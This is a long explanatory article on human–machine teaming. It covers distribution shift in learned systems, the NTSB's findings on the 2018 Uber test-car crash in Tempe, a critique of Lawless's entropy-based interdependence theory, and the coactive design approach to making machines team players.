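# Human–machine teaming under uncertainty and conflict: how far learned machines can decide alone

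## Autonomy, context and teams, and a fatal accident in 2018

Human–machine teaming is the practice of having people and machines share a task in which each must take account of the other. The term also refers to the field that studies such teams, which grew out of research on military crews, process control, manufacturing and health care. For a long time the machines followed rules written by engineers. Many now learn their behaviour from examples, and it is less clear how far people can leave decisions to them. Some researchers hold that a machine trained on one range of situations cannot resolve uncertain or disputed ones by itself, and that only people and machines working interdependently can. Others would give the machine a smaller or larger role.

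### The terms

A *human–machine team* is one or more people and one or more machines that must coordinate to complete a shared task. This definition is close to one in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of US experts for the Air Force. The committee says that an infantry soldier relies heavily on a helmet and a map but does not form a team with them, because a team requires *interdependence*, meaning that what each party can or should do depends on the other. Its example of joint work is the search after a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021. Soldiers and police worked with trained dogs and uncrewed aircraft, and people had to process the aircraft's recordings after each flight.

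*Autonomy* is the ability to act without outside direction, and it is always relative to a task and to whoever would otherwise give the direction. The National Academies committee expresses this as two questions, autonomy from whom and autonomy to do what. A spacecraft that shuts itself down into a safe mode when it detects a fault has high autonomy for protecting itself, though it may have none for choosing where to fly. A person under orders to act only on command has low autonomy for that act, however capable the person is. Lawless (2022), in *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems*, uses the word more strictly, for systems that can respond to situations their designers neither programmed nor anticipated. A car that drives a mapped route by itself is autonomous in the first sense because nobody is steering it, but it may not be in Lawless's sense, because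 it may have no adequate response to an event its designers left out.

Researchers use the term *context* for the circumstances that determine what an observation means and which action is right. A person raising an arm at the kerb may be hailing a taxi or may be a police officer stopping traffic. The right response differs between the two cases, even though the camera image is much the same.

*Uncertainty* means not knowing the state of the world, the effect of an action, or what people want. A driver in fog does not know whether the road is clear, a doctor may not know whether a drug will help this patient, and a travel assistant asked for "something cheap" does not know how much discomfort the traveller will accept. *Conflict* means that parties have opposed interests or disagree about facts or values. Two drivers may want the same gap, two radiologists may read one scan differently, or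 a family and a hospital may disagree about whether to continue treatment. Another scan may settle the radiologists' disagreement but may well not settle the one between the family and the hospital, which is one reason to distinguish conflict from uncertainty.

### What a test of a learned system covers

Engineers who build a learned system begin with a training set, such as a large collection of street images with labels such as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "pedestrian". The system is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. When it produces a label for an image, a training procedure measures how far that output is from the correct label and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the engineers fix the numbers and measure the system's accuracy, which is the share of images it labels correctly in a test set not used in training.

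Using that figure to predict performance on the street assumes that test examples and real situations come from the same joint distribution P(X, Y), where X is the input and Y is the correct label. This means that the same kinds of scene appear in the same proportions, with the same relation between scene and label. Any difference between the situations in training and in use is a *distribution shift*. *Robustness quantification* (2025) observes that people often ignore this shift by tacitly assuming that the two distributions are equal.

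The difference can take several forms. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the relation between input and label, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, a system that learned from daylight images now works at night, but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian. In semantic shift that relation changes, as it would if a city gave an existing road marking a new meaning. For systems that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning), more things can change. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the starting conditions, how the system observes the world, how the world responds to its actions, and the reward, any of which may change alone or with the others. Detecting that a situation is out of distribution therefore doesn't by itself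 identify what has changed.

An example with invented numbers shows how little a good test score may reveal. Suppose a test set holds 10,000 images, of which 10 show a person pushing a bicycle across open road. The system labels 9,900 of the other images correctly and gets all ten of these wrong. Its accuracy is 99%. Now put it on a street where one scene in ten is of that kind, and its accuracy falls to about 89%, although nothing in the system has changed. In symbols, let f be the trained function, P the distribution of the training and test data, Q the distribution in use, and R the expected rate of error. Then

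R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)].

The test estimates R_P(f), and a larger test set makes that estimate more precise but does not affect the bracketed term, which here is about ten percentage points and depends on situations that nobody has sampled. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats this term as a quantity of deployment. It notes that perfect behaviour on the training data need not constrain what the system does elsewhere.

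A small experiment with real networks supports the same point. In *SSA* (2025), researchers trained models on sequences of numbers from a bell curve centred on zero and had them judge whether statements with quantifiers (words such as "every" and "some") were true of a sequence. The models handled sequences much longer than any in training, but their performance dropped sharply when even one number lay far outside the training range. When the task was to infer a linear function from examples, models had near-zero error on familiar functions but made systematic errors on functions from a wider distribution. In each task, the underlying rule had not changed. These were toy problems, and they do not show how a far larger system with broader training would perform.

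The theory also does not show that a learned system must fail in new situations. *From Approximation to Emergence* acknowledges that training on many sources of data often improves transfer, and a system can succeed outside its training data when some stable relation links the old environment to the new. But *context-dependent learning* here means learning whose reliability has been established only for situations like those in training. A classifier with 99% accuracy on dry Arizona streets, for example, has no known accuracy in snow, where it may do well or badly. Accuracy is also an average over many cases, so even a high figure does not guarantee that the system will recognize a particular person in front of the car.

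### The accident in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile route in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90. The software steered, accelerated and braked. An operator in the driver's seat was to watch the road and the software and take over in an emergency. This is an example of *supervisory control*, in which a person sets goals and monitors a machine that carries out the task. At 9:58 p.m. the car struck and killed 49-year-old Elaine Herzberg (Fortune, 2018) as she pushed a bicycle across a road of several lanes, away from any crosswalk.

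The authoritative account of the accident is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Understanding its timeline requires knowing how the software predicted movement. Using cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), the software sorted each object into a class and gave most classes a goal. For example, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. It gave objects in the class "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. The software also used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded them whenever the object's class changed. It did not give pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, but it could infer from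 their movement that they were crossing, as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

From the car's own recordings the NTSB reconstructed the following sequence.

| Seconds before impact | Class of the object | Predicted path, and what the car or operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | No path; outside the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
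| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch, otherwise along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering round is no longer possible; software suppresses action |
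| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alert sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | Operator takes the steering wheel, at 39 mph (63 km/h) |
| 0.7 after impact | – | Operator brakes |

Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time. A second or two of her positions would have shown her heading across the car's lane, but the software kept erasing them, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every prediction placed her outside the car's path.

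Uber's engineers had deliberately built in the pause that followed the recognition of the hazard. They had defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software held back for one second to give itself time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over. The company told investigators that it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. No alert sounded when the second began, and the car covered about 60 feet before it ended. If the permitted braking could not then prevent the collision altogether, the software was designed not to brake hard just to reduce the impact. It sounded the alert and planned to slow down gently. The car had lost a little speed before that point, mostly because it was due to turn right at the next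 junction.

The operator, whom prosecutors later charged over the death, streamed a television show on her phone for the whole trip. Video from inside the car shows that she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the first lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond, and judged this likely to be enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

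The agency found that her inattention was the probable cause, but much of its report concerns the company. Uber's test division had no safety department, safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's. Uber also had the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switch off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of Herzberg's movement, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. Its system avoided her in 17, and in the other three the car hit her at under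 10 mph. The report also lists as contributing factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of such tests.

### Three failures in one accident

The limits of machine learning only partly explain the accident. The system misclassified what it detected, but the NTSB does not trace those errors to a gap in the training data, and engineers had written the rules that made them so harmful (the discarded history, the missing goal, the one-second pause). The situation was also familiar. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing mid-block, and the company's training course rehearsed such encounters with motorised dummies. Uber later changed the rules and ran the accident again in simulation, where the revised software recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before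 the original impact and braked in time. The company ran this test itself on a case it already knew, so the result shows that engineers could repair this particular omission but gives no evidence about any they have yet to discover.

A separate failure was that the system did not alert the operator when its classification kept changing between 5.2 and 2.5 seconds before impact, a sign that its reading was unstable. An alert at 1.2 seconds, when the software recognised the hazard, would have come too late to stop the car short of Herzberg, because by the agency's figures full braking had to begin roughly 2 seconds before impact. A warning early enough to prevent the collision would have had to be based on the earlier changes in classification. Such a warning may not be practical, since an alarm at every change might sound so often that operators would learn to disregard it.

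The operator was not ready to intervene, and a slightly earlier warning would not have changed that, though it would have mattered less if the software had interpreted the road correctly. A NATO working group set out conditions for *meaningful human control* that the National Academies committee repeats: the person needs freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to do so, an understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour. The operator could disengage the software at any moment by touching the brake or the wheel, but by the time she looked up she had about one second to understand why she should. Her own choices explain much of this, though the NTSB also calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people who monitor a mostly reliable machine become less attentive.

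Better perception would have addressed the misreading, better communication would have addressed the silence, and better working conditions or a different division of labour would have addressed the operator's unreadiness. Any one of these might have saved Herzberg if it had come early enough, so people with different ideas about machines can each cite the accident as support.

### Five views and four questions

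Lawless holds that people and machines can resolve uncertainty and conflict only when they are interdependent, and he attributes the Tempe accident to a lack of interdependence between the car and its operator. The National Academies committee wants engineers to design machines as team members that people can understand, predict and trust to the right degree, with a person in charge. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that calling machines teammates misleads users, and he wants machines to remain tools that people command. A fourth group of researchers would train machines to recognise which decisions to pass to a person, a step called *deferral*. A fifth view is that learned machines with broad enough training and testing can act alone, even in many situations that the other views reserve for people.

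The disagreement among them comes down to four questions, on each of which there is evidence.

- Can a learned machine tell that its situation has changed? Deferral depends on it, and so does any machine that is to act alone. Part of the answer turns on *calibration*, the agreement between a machine's stated confidence and how often it is right.
- Can a learned machine handle conflict, where the parties want different things and more data may not bring them together?
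- Do people and machines together decide better than the better of the two would alone? Researchers call that result *complementarity*, and the case for teams assumes that it is attainable.
- Can people give sound judgement at the *handover*, the moment when they take over a task the machine was doing, if they have had little to do until then and have only seconds to act?

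## The view that only interdependent teams can handle uncertainty and conflict

William Lawless, of the mathematics and psychology departments at Paine College in Georgia, has developed this view since about 2017, often with Ranjeev Mittu, Donald Sofge and Ira Moskowitz of the US Naval Research Laboratory. He claims that neither people nor machines alone can work out what an uncertain or disputed situation means, but that together they can, provided that each can question what the other perceives. In *Toward tunable advantages of quantum-like teams*, Lawless (2026) applies the word *interdependence* to rivals, competitors, and predators and their prey as well as to teammates.

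### Closed systems, open systems and debate

The argument starts from a distinction between closed and open systems. In *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems*, Lawless describes a closed model as self-contained, so the only uncertainty that can be studied in it is the model's own complexity. Open systems contain natural uncertainty, competition or conflict. He counts machine learning as a closed-system method because engineers select and label the data and train the system in a laboratory, on a test track or over a familiar route. Its competence is then tied to the context they prepared, and he infers that it may be unable to detect a change of context by itself. He cites a 2021 study in *Science* that used machine learning to find theories of how people make decisions. The study did not test whether a learned system can notice a new situation, so the claim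 needs other evidence.

People have a different limitation. In a well-known drawing, a viewer can see either two faces or a candlestick but never both at once. Lawless calls such a situation *bistable* and thinks that much of social life resembles it. A cook and a waiter in the same restaurant see different things because their jobs barely overlap, and opposing lawyers see the same case differently. Someone who sees a situation one way cannot see it the other way at the same time, but an opponent can see it that way.

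For this reason Lawless regards debate as how free people settle uncertainty. In a courtroom, opposing lawyers argue for rival accounts, a judge limits what they may present, and a neutral jury decides. His example of a decision made without debate is the US drone strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, most of them children. The military concluded in its own review that a "red team", a group whose job is to argue against a decision, might have prevented it. Lawless would like machines to be able to fill that role. He would also like them to tell their human partners when they detect a change in context, explain the causes behind their past actions and future plans, and raise the alarm when a partner becomes inattentive or malicious.

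Lawless, Mittu and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and Human-Machine Teams*, describe a 1983 incident in which a Soviet warning system reported missile launches to Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov after a satellite misread sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov told his duty officer that it was a false alarm. The incident fits the theory in that a person supplied context the machine lacked. But it gives little support to the claim about debate, because Petrov reached his judgement alone and the duty officer passed it up the chain without asking him for an explanation.

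Lawless traces the idea to Kurt Lewin, the founder of social psychology, who held that a group is greater than the sum of its parts. John Thibaut and Harold Kelley then built a theory of interdependence on the mathematics of games, in which each player's result depends on what the others choose. As Lawless tells it, Kelley eventually gave up trying to explain why the preferences people stated before a game did not predict their choices in it. In 1998 the psychologist Edward Jones wrote that people make most of their important decisions when they depend on one another, but that studying interdependence in the laboratory led to "bewildering" complexities. That year David Kenny and colleagues described how to remove the statistical effects of interdependence from experimental data. Lawless thinks this removed what researchers should have studied.

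### The entropy equations

Lawless borrows the concepts of entropy and free energy from physics so that engineers could design for interdependence. *Entropy* measures, roughly, how many ways the parts of a system could be arranged or, in information theory, how unpredictable an outcome is. *Free energy* is energy available to do work. A team has a limited supply of free energy. It uses some on its structure, which includes finding the right members and resolving quarrels, and the rest on the task.

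The structure of a well-fitted team produces less entropy than the total its members produce separately. When members are in conflict or ignore one another, it produces more. As roles interlock, members lose some of their freedom to act separately. In the limit, the team moves as a single unit with one degree of freedom, and its structural entropy falls to zero because the logarithm of 1 is 0. The team can then spend nearly all its free energy on the task. Lawless calls the result *maximum entropy production* and identifies it with the highest productivity. He compares it to hurricanes, the most powerful of which have the tightest structure around the smallest eye.

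The central equation expresses a trade-off:

Δ(structure) × Δ(performance) ≈ C,

where Δ means uncertainty and C is a constant. The model for it is Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. In quantum mechanics, an operator represents each measurable quantity, and when the order of two operators matters (AB ≠ BA), an experimenter cannot in general make both quantities precise at once. Lawless, Moskowitz and Doctor (2023), in *A Quantum-like Model of Interdependence for Embodied Human–Machine Teams*, assume that a team has one operator for structure and another for productivity, and that the order of these matters too. They then propose the trade-off. For the best teams, uncertainty in structure goes to zero and uncertainty in performance to infinity. For the worst, such as a divorcing couple, it is the other way round.

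Lawless and his co-authors treat greater uncertainty in performance as higher productivity, but this equation does not justify that step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 1 and a team halves its structural uncertainty from 1 to 0.5. Its uncertainty in performance then rises from 1 to 2. Uncertainty here is the spread of possible results, not the level of output. A workshop that makes between 80 and 120 chairs a week has twice the spread of one that makes between 90 and 110, but it may well make the same number on average.

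Lawless (2026) writes the relation as ΔSEP × ΔMEP ≥ 1, where SEP stands for structural entropy production and MEP for maximum entropy production. This form is weaker because it sets only a minimum for the product. A team with an uncertainty of 5 in both satisfies it, since their product is 25. The team could cut its structural uncertainty to 1 with no change in performance and still satisfy it. The prediction that a tighter structure must raise ΔMEP requires the product to be close to 1.

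The claim that conflicted teams produce more entropy than their parts contradicts a theorem that Lawless and colleagues cite to support the well-fitted case. Under this theorem, the joint entropy of two parts never exceeds the sum of their separate entropies, and this is true of every pair, including people in conflict. Lawless and colleagues could avoid the contradiction by measuring each member alone, before the team forms, because people who are predictable by themselves might become unpredictable in a quarrel. But then the theorem would no longer support the well-fitted case.

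Much of this is analogy, as its proponents partly acknowledge when they write that they want to borrow from quantum mechanics, not build a quantum-mechanical model of teams. Planck's constant gives the physical principle its scale, and Lawless sets it to 1. He has measured only indirect signs. *Quantum-Like Interdependence Theory Advances Autonomous Human–Machine Teams (A-HMTs)* (Lawless, 2020) takes five oil companies from a newspaper graphic and compares the fall in their share prices over the year to date with the fall on one day of the March 2020 oil shock. It adjusts for revenue per employee as a sign of surplus staff, and reports an R² of 0.97, meaning that a fitted line accounts for 97% of the variation. Five firms is a very small sample, and if the fall over the year includes the one-day fall, the two would tend to agree whatever the staffing. In a 1992 pilot study, a volunteer read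 a script calmly and then angrily, and the angry voice produced twice the energy. This measured energy literally, but only in one person's voice. Neither study gives a procedure that two observers could use to get the same value of S_whole for the same team.

### The studies of 2026

Lawless gives the fullest evidence in the 2026 paper, which reports three case studies and two field studies. In one case, the US Department of Energy closed two tanks of highly radioactive waste at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina in 1997, and then a lawsuit stopped it from closing more. A new law let it resume under Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversight. For more than six years, the department proposed plans and the commission asked for changes. The state's environmental agency feared that the department would miss a legal deadline and turned to a board of local citizens, who publicly demanded that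 the department and the commission settle their differences. They did, and the closures restarted.

Lawless models the dispute as an electrical circuit, with the equation s² + Rs + 1 = 0, where the resistance R represents the citizens. If R is zero, the solutions are s = ±i, which describes an oscillation that never dies away. With any positive R, the oscillation fades. However, he did not measure R or use it to predict when the dispute would end, and the same equation would describe any quarrel that eventually stopped. Lawless drafted the citizens' recommendation himself, so he knows the case well but is hardly a detached observer. He also contrasts Savannah River, where the board decided by majority, with the Hanford site, where the board sought consensus and no tank had closed, but the two sites may differ in many other ways. Still, the case suggests that an audience with some power can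 end a deadlock that two parties had not resolved by arguing.

The second case is company mergers, about half of which fail despite expensive expert advice. Lawless takes this as evidence that the outcomes are random, but a failure rate of about half is not enough to show that. If every merger within an industry succeeded, every merger between industries failed, and the two kinds were equally common, half of all mergers would fail and anyone could predict which. In 2022 he cited a review in which the failure rate was two-thirds.

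In the third case, he argues that what people report about themselves is unrelated to what they do. Self-esteem correlates with other self-reported beliefs, but in a 2005 review it did not correlate with performance in school or at work. He represents this as two quantum state vectors at right angles, although a correlation of zero already has that geometry in ordinary statistics. He also cites a population study in which only 7% of people with suicidal thoughts attempted suicide in the following two years. He does not give the rate among people without such thoughts, which is needed to judge whether the thoughts and the attempts are related.

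In the first field study, Lawless compared four pairs of countries. He predicted that the freer country in each pair, where people can organise their own teams, would have the advantage whatever its military strength.

| Freer country and its rival | GDP per person (thousands) | Freedom score | Military score (lower is stronger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, Iran | 54.1, 5.7 | 77, 11 | 117, 135 |
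| Taiwan, China | 38, 13.3 | 94, 9 | 126, 35 |
| South Korea, North Korea | 33.1, 1.26 | 81, 3 | 73, 265 |
| Ukraine, Russia | 5.4, 14.9 | 51, 12 | 165, 34 |

For each pair of countries, Lawless divides the higher figure by the lower and gives the ratio a minus sign when the less free country is ahead. He then averages the ratios. The averages are 7.57 for income, 12.08 for freedom and −0.85 for military strength, which puts the freer countries ahead on the first two and slightly behind on the third. His ratio for South Korean income, 20.7, does not match his own figures, which give about 26.3 and would raise the income average to about 9. A larger problem is that only the income average could show a benefit of freedom, since freedom cannot count as a benefit of itself and the freer countries are slightly behind in military strength. The Korean pair contributes most of the income average,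 and Russia is well ahead of Ukraine in income. Lawless reports no significance test on the four pairs, and none of the data measure team structure.

In the second field study, Lawless looked for a trade-off between time and energy in ten large economies. He expected organisations in which people work faster to use energy more intensively. He correlated energy use per person with the number of days it took to start a business and found r = −0.53, which is in the predicted direction but not statistically significant. Wealth may explain the correlation, since the richer countries in his table use more energy (r = 0.81) and register businesses faster (r = −0.75). Holding GDP per person constant, with the standard formula for partial correlation, changes −0.53 to about +0.2. Another problem is that he correlated amounts of time and energy, whereas the equation concerns uncertainties.

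None of the five studies includes a learned machine or compares a team with what its members could do separately. Lawless argues that traditional team research cannot carry over from people to machines because it has no equations, whereas a mathematical law would apply to both. That may be right about laws in general, but the five studies do not test the one he proposes.

### Whether independent samples hide dependence

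Lawless also makes two theoretical arguments that don't depend on his field evidence. In *An Entropy Approach to Interdependent Human–Machine Teams*, Lawless and Moskowitz (2025) point out that generative AI tools work with *independent and identically distributed* data, where every example comes from the same distribution and none affects another. They conclude that such data cannot recreate the social interactions that produced them.

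This goes wrong because examples that are independent of one another can still show how teammates' choices depend on each other. Suppose two teammates, Ana and Ben, each choose left or right. Each goes left half the time, and they always match. An observer records both choices in one row per occasion, so about half the rows read "left, left" and the rest read "right, right". The rows are independent, because yesterday's row doesn't help predict today's, but within each row one choice determines the other. A system that learns from 1,000 such rows can predict Ben's choice from Ana's every time. If the observer instead keeps a separate list for each person and shuffles both, the link between their choices is lost. Each list still holds about 500 lefts and 500 rights, but a prediction of Ben's choice from Ana's will be right only half the time.

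The same example bears on the entropy claim. Each person's choice carries one bit of uncertainty, so the two choices counted separately carry two bits, but the pair carries only one because the second choice adds nothing new. The whole therefore has less entropy than the sum of its parts, which follows from ordinary probability without any quantum theory. But the pair would also carry exactly one bit if Ana and Ben always chose opposite sides and so never got a table through a door, so low entropy shows that their actions are linked but not that they work well together.

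Lawless also insists that correlation is not causation, which is a better argument. The rows look the same whether Ben follows Ana, Ana follows Ben, or both follow a sign on the wall. If a stranger replaces Ana, what Ben does next depends on which of these is true. To find out, someone would have to intervene and watch, or know more about the pair. Independence between rows can also fail, for instance if Ben remembers that Ana misled him last week. Engineers can often handle memory by treating a whole sequence of meetings as one example. A machine that changes people's behaviour by joining their team is harder to handle, because the old records come from teams without it. Records of past teams may therefore be a poor guide to a new one. This is a real limit on learned machines, but it comes from what the records cover and also applies to people who join a new team.

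### Tensors and entanglement

The argument from tensors goes further because it concerns the networks themselves. In machine learning, a *tensor* is an array of numbers, such as a list, a table or a stack of tables. In quantum mechanics, two particles are not entangled if their joint state is a *tensor product* of two separate states. Lawless and Moskowitz conclude that interdependence is like entanglement and "cannot be represented by a tensor product", and present this as a limit on the tensors of generative AI.

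The quoted words are correct for Ana and Ben. Their joint probabilities form this table:

| | Ben left | Ben right |
|---|---|---|
| Ana left | 1/2 | 0 |
| Ana right | 0 | 1/2 |

If the table were a product of separate probabilities, the zero at the top right would require that either Ana never goes left or Ben never goes right. But each of them goes left half the time and right half the time, so the table does not factor. It is still a two-by-two array of numbers, or tensor, that any computer can store. The same is true of an entangled quantum state, whose coefficients form an array that does not factor. Lawless and Moskowitz draw a conclusion about all arrays from a statement that is true only of products of separate parts.

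A network with only one adjustable number, w, can learn how Ben's choice depends on Ana's. Let a be −1 when Ana goes left and +1 when she goes right, and let the network give 1/(1 + e^(−wa)) as the probability that Ben goes right. Training on the paired rows increases w, and at w = 5 the network gives the correct side a probability of more than 99%.

Quantum mechanics does contain correlations that no single table of joint probabilities for all the possible measurements can reproduce. They appear when physicists choose among several different measurements on each of two entangled particles. Similar results from teams of people would be a strong reason to use quantum mathematics for them, but none of the studies in the 2026 paper tests for this. In that paper, Lawless is more cautious about machines than the argument suggests. He limits his claim to generative AI "as currently constituted"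 and allows that tensors and machine learning may one day lead to a solution to the problem of interaction.

### "Not decomposable"

For outside support, Lawless and his co-authors rely heavily on a National Academies committee's statement that the "performance of a team is not decomposable to, or an aggregation of ...". Lawless takes this to mean that nobody can find out why a team works by taking it apart. In the committee's report, the statement directly follows a definition of teams, and the next sentence refers to it as "this description". The committee cites two earlier works on interdependence but gives no data at that point. Lawless and his co-authors themselves write that the committee had no evidence for the statement, but they also call it a "seminal finding" and count it among the first direct outside evidence for their theory.

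A description cannot serve as evidence if it rules out counterexamples by definition. If a team is defined as a group whose performance is more than the sum of its members' performances, then a group whose results only add up is not a counterexample, because it does not count as a team.

The sentence is partly right, because when Ana and Ben earn a point for each match, we can't sensibly say how much of the point is Ana's. Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one person's action depends on the other's. Researchers can study interactions by changing one member at a time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two novices complete 4 jobs an hour, a novice and an expert complete 5, and two experts complete 10. The first expert adds 1 job and the second adds 5, so no fixed contribution per expert fits the totals. Researchers would still learn how the result depends on who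 works with whom. This supports Lawless's advice to test a team as a team, in the conditions where it will work, but goes against his stronger conclusion that an observer cannot learn how the members contribute.

He also cites Jonathon Cummings, who studied about 500 scientific teams and reported that the best were highly interdependent. This is closer to independent evidence, although Lawless and colleagues call the finding anecdotal, and it concerns teams of people.

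### Two readings of the accident in Tempe

Lawless has written about the Uber accident both before and after the final investigation. The 2019 editorial relied on the NTSB's preliminary report. According to that report, the car detected Herzberg 6 seconds before impact and selected emergency braking at 1.3 seconds, but the emergency brakes were not operational. Lawless and colleagues concluded that, for their purposes, the car "performed appropriately" and that "the machine worked and the human operator failed". They did fault the car for not sharing its information, which they thought it could have done almost 5 seconds before the operator became aware of the danger.

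The final timeline does not support that verdict. Five seconds before impact, the software could not have warned of a pedestrian, because it had neither identified Herzberg as one nor predicted that she would enter the car's path. The complaint that it gave no alert is fair for the last 1.2 seconds, but by then an alert would have come too late.

In *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems*, Lawless works from the final report and lists the software's flaws, but still concludes that the cause was a lack of interdependence between car and operator. This is hard to defend as the only cause. In the later simulations, Uber's corrected software and, in most variants, Volvo's own braking system avoided the collision without the operator's help, which suggests that a better machine could have prevented it alone.

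Lawless's proposal for such cars is more persuasive than his diagnosis. He says the car should have recognised its operator's complacency and stopped safely. Engineers would not need a theory of entropy to build a car that monitors its operator's gaze. Such a car could have alerted this operator or pulled over during her long look down on the first lap, well before the software had to classify anyone in the road.

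At that point, however, the machine would be acting on its own judgement. Lawless and colleagues want the same in other emergencies, such as an airliner that takes control from a suicidal copilot, or a fighter plane that takes control when its pilot loses consciousness. Systems that do the latter are already in service on the F-16. Lawless calls their interdependence partial, because nobody can ask such a machine what it is thinking or planning. But an unconscious pilot contributes nothing to the decision, so these cases count against the claim that only people and machines together can resolve a dangerous situation. They fit the weaker claim that people and machines are safer when each can monitor and correct the other. Researchers can test that by comparing such a team with the person alone and the machine alone.

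## The view that machines should be designed as team members

If people and machines are safer when each can monitor and correct the other, engineers need to know what to build to make that possible. A group of cognitive scientists and roboticists, many of them at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), has worked on this since the early 2000s. They share Lawless's interest in interdependence but don't use his entropy theory. They look for specific ways in which particular people and machines depend on each other. For example, a robot may be unable to tell whether it has gripped a hose, while its operator can see that it has. Engineers can turn each such dependence into a design requirement and test whether the system meets it.

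### Joint activity

In 1996 Herbert Clark, who studied how people use language, described how much coordination two people need to hold a conversation, since each has to follow the other while preparing a reply and judging when to begin it. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004), Klein, Feltovich and colleagues extended his account to relay races, road traffic and the coaching of football teams. They call an activity *joint* when the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the other does. By this definition, two musicians who play the same piece in separate rooms are not acting jointly, and neither are two researchers who work in parallel, each writing half a paper, and then combine the halves.

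Joint activity depends on a *Basic Compact*, a usually unspoken agreement to help with coordination and to warn the others before dropping out. In one example, Bob drives home from a party behind Alice's car because she knows the way and he does not. If Alice has agreed to lead, she drives more slowly and avoids short cuts that are hard to follow. If a third person made the arrangement, each driver may be unsure what the other agreed to. Bob may then see Alice take side streets, decide she is lost and turn off, while she circles back to look for him.

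The compact has three requirements. The parties must be able to predict each other's actions, including how long they will take. They must be able to redirect each other when conditions change. They must also share relevant knowledge and assumptions, called *common ground*. Klein and colleagues describe a brain operation in which the patient's heart slowed suddenly and the treatment then made it race. A senior anaesthetist returned to the room, looked at the monitors and remarked on the fast pulse. His colleague replied that it was better than a slow one. That was enough to correct the senior anaesthetist's understanding of what had happened, because both knew the operation and its dangers. Teams lose common ground as events unfold, so they have to keep checking and repairing it.

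Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, ask what a machine would need to work as part of a team. They did not expect any machine foreseeable at the time to enter fully into the kind of compact people make with one another, but thought that one might eventually join a team as a young child or a novice does. In one of their examples, ice forms on an aircraft's wing, and the autopilot can correct for the uneven lift without the crew noticing. The crew learns of the problem only when the autopilot nears the limit of what it can correct, and may then take over too late or unprepared.

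The obvious remedy is for the machine to signal that it is approaching its limit, but Klein, Woods and colleagues leave open how it should decide when to do so. An alarm with a fixed threshold usually sounds too early or too late. They also warn that a machine may become harder to predict if it adapts to its operator, and that operators may then be less willing to adapt to it. Engineers who retrain a learned machine to improve it may likewise make it behave differently from how its operators have learned to expect.

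### From teamwork to engineering requirements

Advice such as "communicate well" is little use to somebody writing control software, so *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) starts from *capacity*. Capacity is everything a party needs in itself to do an activity competently alone. A robot that fetches a can of soda needs to find the refrigerator, open it, recognise the can and have enough battery left. A party is *dependent* in a given context when it lacks some of the capacity required there, so an independent robot may become dependent when its battery runs low.

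*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two parts of autonomy: self-sufficiency, the ability to operate without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner is self-sufficient at cleaning a room. The Mars rover had little self-directedness because NASA's engineers controlled it tightly. Making a machine more self-sufficient does not determine how far others should be able to direct it.

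Interdependence, as defined in 2014, is the set of complementary relationships that parties use to manage their dependencies in a joint activity. Some of these relationships are *required*, as when a robot that can lift 50 pounds needs help with anything heavier. Others are *opportunistic*, because the performer could manage alone but would do better with a warning to watch its step or the news that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams differ from good ones in how they handle opportunistic relationships, but this is an impression from their own work, and they give no measurements.

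Meeting one dependency can create another. A blind person relies on a guide dog to get around obstacles, and so must tell the dog where to go. An alarm in a test car would likewise require the operator to hear it, understand it and not grow tired of it.

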